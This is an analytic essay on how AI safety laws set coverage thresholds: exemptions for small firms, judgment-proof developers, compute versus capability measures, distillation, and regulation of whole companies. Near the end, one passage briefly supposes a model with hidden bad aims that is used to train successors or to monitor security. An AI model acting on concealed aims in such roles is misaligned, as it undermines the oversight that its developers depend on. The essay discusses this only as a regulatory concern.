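The main economic argument for lighter rules on small firms is that they are less able to afford compliance. If a yearly audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $2 million regardless of the developer's size, a company earning $10 million a year would spend 20% of its revenue on them, while one earning $10 billion would spend 0.02%. Economists call lighter requirements for smaller firms *tiering*. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that if compliance costs less per unit of size for larger firms, tiered rules can make some people better off than uniform rules do, without making anyone worse off. Their result holds only "under certain circumstances", so it does not support exemptions in general.

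A simple model by Bradford, in *Does Size Matter*, shows where the threshold should go. Complying with a rule has a fixed cost plus a variable cost that grows with the firm's size, while the benefit of the rule grows with size from zero. Regulating a very small firm then costs more than it achieves, and the regulator should exempt a firm if

size < fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit of size − variable cost per unit of size).

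Suppose a duty to protect a chatbot's users costs $2 million plus 10 cents per user and prevents 50 cents of harm per user. Each user then adds a net benefit of 40 cents, so the threshold is $2 million ÷ $0.40, or 5 million users. Covering a developer with 3 million users would cost $2.3 million and prevent only $1.5 million of harm.

Size in this formula can be any quantity, but Bradford argues that it should usually be one that rises with the rule's benefits, such as a factory's output for a pollution rule. For diffuse harm from AI, that quantity is the number of uses, so even the standard argument for small-business exemptions doesn't support exempting a company with few employees and 50 million users.

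Catastrophic harm changes the result more fundamentally, because a safety duty then has some benefit even when a developer has no users. Suppose the same duty also reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, whatever the number of users. That reduction is worth $1 million a year, and it lowers the threshold from 5 million users to 2.5 million. A reduction of 0.3 points is worth $3 million a year, which is more than the fixed cost, so the regulator should not exempt any developer.

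The law professor Richard Pierce objected to small-business exemptions, arguing that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that this would lower the right threshold but not eliminate it, since a small enough firm would do almost no harm and still face the fixed cost. That reply works for a dry cleaner or a restaurant, but not for a developer whose model could enable a catastrophe, because that developer's potential for harm doesn't shrink toward zero with its payroll.

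Firms can share fixed compliance costs by hiring a contractor that spreads the work over many clients, as Bradford notes, and outside AI auditors might do the same. Total compliance costs also don't always weigh most on the smallest firms. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimated that compliance costs for American firms with around 500 employees are 47% higher than for small firms and 18% higher than for large ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. A Cato Institute research brief attributes this pattern to large firms' savings from giving the work to specialists and to tiering, which already spares small firms many requirements. The companies with the best claim to relief may therefore be those just above an exemption's size limit.

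### Why a high compliance cost need not justify an exemption

In *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, Douglas and Land Pejoska find that tiering a rule by firm size can raise its net benefit but can also discourage small firms from growing past the threshold.

Kaplow's model takes these reactions into account. Firms differ in productivity, which the government can't observe, and even regulated output does some harm. When the government exempts firms below a certain output, the most productive firms grow past the threshold and comply, moderately productive firms hold their output at exactly the threshold, and the least productive stay below it.

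A firm that shrinks to avoid regulation may do more harm or less. Suppose it would have made 100 units under regulation, each causing $2 of harm, but instead makes 60 without regulation. Total harm falls from $200 to $180 if each unregulated unit causes $3 of harm, but rises to $300 if each causes $5. Kaplow concludes that higher compliance costs need not justify a larger exemption, and that it may be best to have no exemption. One reason is that compliance costs discourage harmful output, much as a tax would.

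A developer could respond to a compute threshold in the same way, by ending its training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. That might be good if it makes the model less capable. But if the developer makes up for the missing training with more inference compute or distillation, the public faces a similar danger without getting the safety reports.

By Bradford's reasoning, if regulating a firm prevents more harm than it costs, the regulator should cover the firm even if the rule drives it out of business. But that comparison needs to include what other people lose when the firm closes. A start-up may force its larger competitors to cut prices, or may invent methods that others copy. Kaplow deliberately leaves competition policy and imperfect capital markets out of his model, so we can't use it to judge how much they matter.

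### The judgment-proof problem

The economics of accidents gives a reason to require more in advance from small firms that lack money, whereas the argument from fixed costs supports requiring less of them. A company is *judgment proof* if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage as though it did only $30,000, since that is all he can lose.

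If an AI developer has a 1% chance of causing $500 million in harm, the expected harm is $5 million. A developer with $5 million in assets can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. A developer with $10 billion in assets and the same model expects to pay the full $5 million.

Now suppose that a $200,000 round of testing would halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 million in expected harm, so it is worth doing. The large company would save that full amount in expected damages and so has a financial reason to pay for the testing, but the small one would save only $25,000 and has a financial reason to skip it. Shavell adds that such a firm may also take up a dangerous activity it should have avoided altogether. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

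The legal rule affects how serious the problem is. Under *strict liability* a company pays for any harm it causes, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took too little care. If the testing cost $40,000, the small developer would still skip it under strict liability, because its expected payment would fall by only $25,000. Under negligence it would do the testing if courts accepted this as adequate care, because it would then avoid the whole $50,000 payment. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) reaches the opposite result for care that costs money rather than effort. Neither rule gives the small developer a reason to buy the $200,000 test.

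Each remedy has a drawback. Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for expected harm through its premium, but a fair premium for the developer in the example would be $5 million a year, which is everything it owns. Insurance may also reduce care if the insurer can't see what precautions the company takes. The law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that both requirements may exclude people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. His 1986 article describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. Its owner might be willing to pay for the expected loss but unable to pay for the worst one.

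Regulating safety in advance avoids this difficulty, because a firm must take the required precautions before it may begin. A standard reason for regulating is that firms may be unable to pay damages, and Kaplow notes the irony that regulators often exempt small firms, for which this reason is strongest. He adds that a bad reputation may also deter small firms less.

The same reasoning affects how a legislature should enforce the duties. A company with $5 million can't pay a $50 million fine any more than it can pay $50 million in damages, so enforcing a duty only by fining companies afterward partly recreates the problem. Requiring companies to pass an inspection before release avoids it. New York's penalty clause provides no fines for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, so the companies that liability deters least have even less incentive to comply.

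This argument has two limits. First, whether a company is judgment proof depends on its assets relative to the harm, not on its headcount. Moonshot had 300 employees but had raised billions of dollars, so a court could take a great deal from it. Second, a large enough catastrophe would make almost any company judgment proof. If a model helped cause a pandemic that did $1 trillion in damage, a developer with $10 billion could pay only 1% of it. The argument therefore supports advance duties for every developer, large or small, whose model could cause such a disaster.

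Regulation need not replace liability. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares them on four grounds: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. AI developers usually know more about their models than a regulator does, which favors liability. Their limited assets and the difficulty of tracing an attack to a particular model favor regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers may escape paying.

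### The same standard of care

The starting principle of tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, seems to rule out exemptions for small developers. In a negligence case, the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, and poverty is not normally an excuse. For example, the owner of a single truck has to keep its brakes working just as a haulage company does.

Shavell's model supplies an economic reason. The efficient level of care is the one that minimizes

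cost of care + (probability of an accident at that level of care × harm if it happens).

The injurer's assets do not appear in this expression. They affect how much care he will choose to take, but not how much he should take.

One reply is that the same standard can require different precautions from different developers. A developer whose model can't help with weapons has little to gain from testing it for weapons knowledge, so reasonable care requires less of that testing. The requirement depends on risk, so it would be equally light for a large company with the same model.

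A better reply for small developers is that the law can require them to take care without making them prove it in as much detail. The truck owner must maintain his brakes, but he doesn't need a compliance department to document it. Many frontier-safety duties, such as publishing a framework or undergoing an annual audit, exist mainly to let outsiders check whether a developer is being careful. A legislature could require every developer of a dangerous model to test it and secure its weights, but let small developers file a shorter report. Some paperwork does prevent harm, however, especially when outsiders couldn't otherwise discover that a company had skipped its tests. And if a small company provides a public benefit that its customers don't pay for, the government can subsidize its testing instead of exempting it from testing.

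### The California working group's analysis

Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2025 report led to California's SB 53, divide thresholds into four types. Developer-level thresholds are based on properties of the company, such as headcount. Cost-level thresholds are based on the resources used to build the model, such as training compute. Model-level thresholds are based on what the model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Impact-level thresholds are based on the model's effect on society, such as its number of commercial users.

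They mainly advise matching the threshold to the law's purpose. If legislators want to protect start-ups, headcount or revenue may be appropriate. If they want to discourage the misuse of dangerous abilities, they should use test results for those abilities. If they are worried about large-scale disruption from widely used models, they should measure impact, including the kind of use. This agrees with the two-part formula, in which capability is central to catastrophic harm and reach is central to diffuse harm.

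The working group then gives three practical tests, much like those in the July 2025 version of SB 53. The first is when the quantity becomes known. Developers learn a model's impact last, only after release, and a law can't sensibly impose rules about training data on a developer that finds out it is covered once the model is in use.

The second test is whether people can measure the quantity and agree on the method. The third is whether outsiders can verify it. The working group points to an earlier New York AI rule that many companies never complied with because it let them decide whether it applied to them. Outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model, but they may need information from the data center to check training compute.

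Applying the formula and the three tests to the six bases gives the following comparison.

| Basis | Relation to expected harm | When known | Ease of measurement | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | None directly | Before training | Easy | Payroll records |
| Revenue | Loosely follows paid use | Before training, for past years | Easy | Company accounts |
| Development spending | Pays for compute | Estimate before training | Depends on which costs count | Company accounts |
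| Training compute | Proxy for capability | Estimate before training | Fairly settled methods | Data-center records |
| Capability | Damage made possible; harm per use | After training | Experts disagree on tests | Repeat the tests |
| Reach | Number of uses; people with access | After release | Hard for open-weight models | Company or market data |

The bases that are easiest to administer have the weakest connection to harm. Headcount, for example, does well on all three practical tests but has no direct connection to harm.

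Bommasani and colleagues nonetheless warn against generic company-size thresholds. They point out that DeepSeek was a small company when it built a highly influential model, and that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might count as relatively small by measures such as headcount. Such thresholds would also cover companies like the insurer with the letter sorter.

They view training compute more favorably but advise against using it alone. Different kinds of models, such as those for text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given ability. Compute also doesn't show who will use the model. They conclude that it may work best as an easily applied first filter to pick out developers for closer examination. If the metric stops working, they would let regulators replace it, not just change the threshold.

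### Criticism of the draft

The working group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Many respondents wanted thresholds that could change over time. Everyone who discussed training compute accepted that it had significant flaws, but some called it useful and necessary, while others wanted the working group to reject it more firmly. The final report criticized using compute alone more strongly than the draft had.

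In a published response, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) agreed that compute combined with other measures was preferable to company size. But they thought the three practical tests were incomplete and proposed four more: how closely the quantity tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether they are covered, and how well it will adapt to change. The first addition is the most important, because without it headcount would look like an excellent basis. The working group's advice to match the threshold to the law's purpose already addresses much of this, and its final report kept to three tests.

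Arnold and Bernardo also defended training compute against the objection that developers can now increase capability by using more compute at inference. They argued that if two models get the same inference compute, the one that took more compute to train will usually do better. They recommended using training compute as the first filter and capability tests as the second, which would spare most developers the cost of testing.

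They worried most that legislators would fail to provide for updates. They suggested a clause confining updates to the most advanced models and those that materially increase a named risk, to reassure companies that an agency would not extend the law without limit. As the comparison of legal texts showed, California's legislature kept the power to change the threshold rather than giving it to an agency.

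Another of their suggestions was to exempt a model that had been in use for months without materially contributing to a particular risk. This makes sense for diffuse harm, where millions of uses quickly produce evidence, but much less sense for catastrophes. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have a 99.5% chance of getting through its first six months without one, so those six months would provide almost no evidence that it was safe.

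### What theory cannot settle

Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), written after the California report, finds no scientific consensus on how to design thresholds. Some researchers favor well-designed compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

Much of this disagreement is about facts that the formula for expected harm can't settle. The formula shows that compute can affect expected harm through capability, but not how well compute predicts capability. It is consistent with large companies being more careful, and with a company's conduct as a whole mattering more than any single model, but evidence is needed to establish whether either is true. Evidence is also needed to estimate how many more attacks to expect when a developer releases a model's weights.

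In the earlier example, whether to regulate a developer with one million users depends on how much the duty reduces risk. A regulator should exempt the developer if the duty lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, but should impose the duty if the reduction is 0.3 points. Nobody can yet estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

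## Measurements of models: does training compute track capability and danger?

Researchers have used several methods to measure how well training compute predicts capability. Nearly all their data are scores on academic tests, and they know much less about how well those scores predict danger.

### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb given earlier, six operations per active parameter per training token, needs only two numbers, and developers of open-weight models often publish both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

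6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

DeepSeek-V3, released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and by the operations each performed per second. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours for its model, and DeepSeek about 2.7 million for its main training run. Dividing the first method's count of operations by this chip time gives about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per chip per second for both models. That is a realistic speed for chips of that generation, so the two methods agree.

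Outsiders can't do this for most closed models, because the developers publish neither set of numbers. The research organization Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute by working backward from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. On models whose compute was already known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because making them requires assuming that it does.

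### Two similar models on opposite sides of 10^25

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gives these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 73.3 | 75.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 59.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8 | 90.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute, but scored higher on three of the tests and only a tenth of a point lower on the other. The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls between the two models, so the Act presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses systemic risk but does not presume this of DeepSeek-V3. The American threshold of 10^26 is above both. One pair can't show how common such errors are, but these were two of the best open-weight models of 2024.

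### Heim and Koessler's case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest early defense of compute thresholds. Its argument starts from scaling laws, which show that a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more training compute. Models with lower loss tend to do better at useful tasks, and a more capable model can also help a malicious user do more. It will probably attract more users too, so a failure could do more harm.

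They add that compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training, and that the company renting out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model. The measure is also hard to evade, because cutting a training run short makes the model worse, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without making it much less capable.

They also argue that a compute threshold spares start-ups and academics, because larger training runs cost more and these groups have less to spend. This protection weakens over time, because the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years in the data they cite.

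Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more provisional the duties tied to it should be. A developer that crosses the compute threshold should notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks. It might also have to take a few precautions, which it could drop if the tests found nothing. The test results should determine what else it must do. Heim and Koessler would not use compute at all for rules on copyright, privacy, discrimination or liability.

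### Hooker's case against

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker reached the much harsher conclusion that compute thresholds as implemented were shortsighted and likely to fail. At the time, she led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, a company that trains and sells language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her essay into advice for policymakers. The company has a commercial interest in which models a law covers, though that doesn't make her evidence wrong.

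Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. However, the laws count training operations, not parameters. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the training compute. That gap is still large, and it supports her point that better data and training methods can make up for less computation. Both models were also well below every general threshold in force, so the example is weak evidence on whether models above 10^25 operations differ from those below it.

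Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Larger models do tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, but this happens at sizes far below either threshold. She also notes that no deployed model met the American threshold at the time, so the rule addressed only future dangers.

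She proposes resetting the threshold each year to a percentile of the models released, and using an index of several measurements instead of compute alone.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misreads the purpose of thresholds. If a threshold only selects models for testing, much of her evidence is less relevant, because the threshold doesn't have to rank models correctly. This use still requires that hardly any model below the threshold is dangerous, and in 2024 neither side could show whether that was true. Heim and Koessler largely agree with Hooker about the choice of numbers, since they say the risk at any given level of compute is highly uncertain.

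### How closely compute predicts scores

The largest recent measurement comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation in which a model's score depends on its training compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model.

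Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among the major developers. A tenfold increase in compute raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.2, enough to take a model from 50% correct to 69%.

Of the two models in the table, Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.3% on MMLU-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 scored 75.9%. According to the equation, a model as efficient as Llama but with only DeepSeek-V3's compute would score about 54%.

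Differences in efficiency of that size are not rare. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. An efficient model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold.

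Their most quoted finding is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which measures something different from the 32%. They took the best models of their day, Llama 2 70B in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and calculated how much of each one's score the equation attributes to compute. The result suggests that a developer needs an enormous training run to set a new record, but it doesn't mean that compute can rank the models that come close to the record.

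The higher figure also depends on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. According to the paper, the compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so this seems to put GPT-4.5 at around 4 × 10^27. OpenAI has not published the number, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, about 60 times lower. If Epoch's estimate is closer, the equation would attribute less of GPT-4.5's score to compute.

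### The falling compute needed for a given ability

Even if compute perfectly predicted capability among this year's models, a fixed threshold would become inaccurate, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same score. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) collects estimates of this yearly decline, which range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. His best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

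Several better-known estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that work out at about threefold or fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got fourfold, fivefold or twentyfold, depending on which generation of Llama models it used to set the relation between compute and capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end. It tracked the least compute any model needed to match a score that others had already reached. A reply on LessWrong objected that this result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers reportedly used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used unusually large amounts of compute, the next model to match it will make progress look rapid.

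These differences matter for the law. Suppose a dangerous ability today takes a training run of 10^26 operations. At threefold progress a year, a developer could reach it with less than 10^25 operations in about two years. That would take one year at tenfold progress and about seven months at sixtyfold.

Ho gives two reasons why the averages may be misleading. Much of the gain probably comes from better training data, which a small developer may be able to copy or buy. But some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one set of experiments he describes, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The more progress comes from improvements of this second kind, the less it benefits developers with little compute, and the longer a threshold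 stays useful. But the experiments used tiny models, and Ho warns against extrapolating from them.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Until about 2024, developers used most of their compute for *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. They have since put much more into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, in research listed under *AI software progress*, found that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on training a smaller model further after pre-training. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the decline, so this probably wasn't a lasting break between compute and capability. But GPT-5 shows that a company can release a better model with less training compute.

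DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer case. The company trained it from V3 by reinforcement learning, and it scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond against V3's 59.1%. DeepSeek reports that the extra training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly a twentieth of what V3 needed. Total training compute therefore stayed near 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

To take account of inference compute as well, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of logarithms:

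capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

If b were half of a, a developer could make up for a training run one-tenth the size by using 100 times as much inference compute. The formula is imperfect, according to its source, and the weights probably differ between tasks.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warns that using more computation at inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as those above it. He adds that performance tends to level off as inference computation grows, and that researchers need considerable work to get past each plateau, so giving a model of GPT-4's generation 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it.

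Ord thinks counting inference compute toward the threshold would cause serious problems, because the total would depend on how people use a model. The same model might be below the threshold when it answers a customer's question and above it when it works on a hard problem for a week. The customer may also pay for the extra computation, in which case the developer can't know the total in advance.

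### Distillation

DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, is a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT. According to Ho, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute.

The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company could use the technique to stay below 10^25 by training a large "teacher" and then a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable. Fenwick adds that this may not work in Europe, where the Commission can also use benchmarks and other indicators to classify a model.

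A legislature might try to close the gap by counting the compute used to generate the student's training data, as a recital of the EU's AI Act suggests, but this would achieve little. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion active parameters generates 100 billion tokens of training data. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^22 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 1.8 × 10^24 for its own training. Generating the data adds less than 5%, which leaves the student far below the 10^25 threshold. The total would pass the threshold only if it also included the compute used to train the teacher. Including that may be reasonable when one company owns both models, but a start-up that trains its model on the output of another company's model usually can't find out how much compute the teacher's training took.

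### Small biological models

Some of the models that worry biosecurity specialists train on DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and they are small. Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Biden's executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, but none of the laws in the earlier comparison that are now in force has a similar provision. The American state laws and the EU's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models, so a specialized biological model of any size could fall outside them.

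The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, released Evo 2 in 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to 2.2 × 10^24 operations under the formula. This is 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about a fiftieth of the general one. Also in 2025, researchers from the institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

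Those viruses are harmless to people. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. Including them would have barely changed the training compute but probably made the model more dangerous. For such models, a rule about training data would therefore track the danger better than a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^23 operations also covers models that predict the shapes of useful proteins, many of which have no obvious connection to weapons. It can pick out models worth a closer look, as Heim and Koessler recommend for language models, but it can't distinguish the dangerous biological models from the harmless ones.

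### How many models a fixed threshold catches

More training runs pass any fixed compute threshold as chips become cheaper and companies invest more. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25 operations and two above the American threshold of 10^26 in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one.

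Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. For 2027, its slow scenario gave 10 models and its fast scenario gave 80. It left out models that developers keep secret. It also counted a model and its later variants once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are one model, though a law might treat them as two.

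No reliable public count exists for late 2026 to check these forecasts against. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 models might belong on it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months. Outsiders can't say how many did, according to Ritchie (2026) in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, because none of the leading developers publishes its training compute, and researchers lack even a rough estimate for almost every leading model of the past year. Where they have an estimate, it can be off by a factor of 30, so an estimate of 3 × 10^25 could mean anything from 10^24, far below the European threshold, to 9 × 10^26, far above the American one.

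Ritchie notes that the companies know their own figures, because they need them for regulatory reporting. *Article 52* of the AI Act, on classification, also requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade-secret protection. So regulators may be able to apply a compute threshold even though few figures are public.

Whether a threshold becomes over-inclusive as more models cross it depends on why the law exists, though the growing count is often taken as proof. If developers get three times as much out of each operation every year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2028 will be about as capable as one that took 8 × 10^26 in 2024. More models will be above the threshold, and each will be able to do more than a model trained with the same compute in 2024.

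### Replies to the critics

Defenders of compute thresholds have three main replies. One is to keep raising the threshold. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposed testing every model above a certain size for dangerous abilities and raising the threshold if the tests found none. Kumar and Manning calculated that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would cover only 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could manage. Hooker's percentile would have a similar effect.

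Raising the threshold along with the largest training run works for detecting an ability when it first appears, since the largest runs are the most likely to produce it, but works badly for tracking the ability afterward. Epoch's projections assume that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about 21-fold in two years. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability falls 9-fold if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 100-fold if it improves tenfold. If a threshold started at the right level for some weapons-related ability and rose with the largest run, after two years it would be between 190 and 2,100 times too high for that ability. The Transformer article acknowledges the problem and sets it aside. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, propose reviewing the threshold regularly instead of moving it by a fixed rule, which at least allows a regulator to lower it.

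Another reply, from Heim and Koessler, is that compute should only decide which models deserve scrutiny. This answers most complaints about over-inclusion, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have to do some tests and paperwork but would then face no further restrictions. It doesn't help with under-inclusion, because nobody has to test a dangerous model that never reaches the threshold. Some versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 tried to fix this by also covering models with capabilities similar to those above the threshold. Bommasani similarly suggests that thresholds based on both compute and test results might work better than either alone.

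The last reply is to count all stages of training. Heim and Koessler argued against this in 2024. They said that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so including it would change little, and that companies would have to recalculate the total for every new version. They accepted that later training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. The reinforcement learning behind GPT-5 has weakened their argument that the later stages are too small to matter, and California and the EU both count them. But counting every stage would not have covered R1, whose extra training used little compute, and it leaves out compute used for inference. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that does not govern what happens after training.

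### From correlation to danger

Because compute correlates with capability across hundreds of models, a large difference in compute is good evidence of a difference in capability. If the insurer's letter sorter has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its training took 6 × 10^21 operations. To match a typical model trained with 10^25 operations, it would have to be more than 1,500 times as efficient, far outside the 41-fold range that Mertens and colleagues found. A regulator can safely leave it alone without testing it. The correlation is little help with a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, because ordinary differences in efficiency are larger than the gap between that model and the 10^25 threshold.

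MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so its scores don't measure danger either. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the efficiency range grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics. A developer could also train a model specifically for hacking or virology, and compute may then predict those abilities less well than it predicts general knowledge.

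In Heim and Koessler's chain from compute to loss to capability to risk, compute could be only moderately correlated with risk even if every link were strong. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only 26% of the variation in risk.

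Nobody has measured how danger changes with capability. More capable models can help attackers more, but they also make fewer mistakes and may resist manipulation better, and Heim and Koessler say we lack the data to tell which effect is greater. Cohere's paper compares compute thresholds to the weight below which doctors give a newborn extra care. Doctors set that weight using the recorded outcomes of a great many births. No such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI models, so there is no data to show whether the danger begins at 10^25, 10^26 or some other number of operations.

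## Company records: do headcount, revenue and spending track risk?

A legislature that doubts that training compute tracks risk could regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House science office after writing it, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They propose identifying by law the few companies that build the most advanced systems and overseeing everything those companies do with them.

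### Dangers that belong to the company

Rules about finished models would miss some dangers. A company might guard its training methods so badly that a foreign government steals them and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur without checking his background, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch him. It might also use a model only internally, for instance to trade on financial markets. The danger then depends partly on the staff and other software involved.

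Two models can also be more dangerous together than either alone. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a company's best model can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a much weaker model at the same company has some. Anyone who connected the two would have a capable agent with the missing knowledge. A hundred small models working as a team might also be as dangerous as one large model, though each took little compute to train.

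If a company uses a model with hidden bad aims to train its successors or monitor its computer security, the failure can also spread, so every later system is suspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks for this reason. Regulators supervise the bank itself because it can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight by managing itself badly. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

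A law that oversees the company also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers adjust and combine their systems all the time, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which adjustments produce one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme, a company would report at regular intervals on any major abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or offering. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered directly by dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for them.

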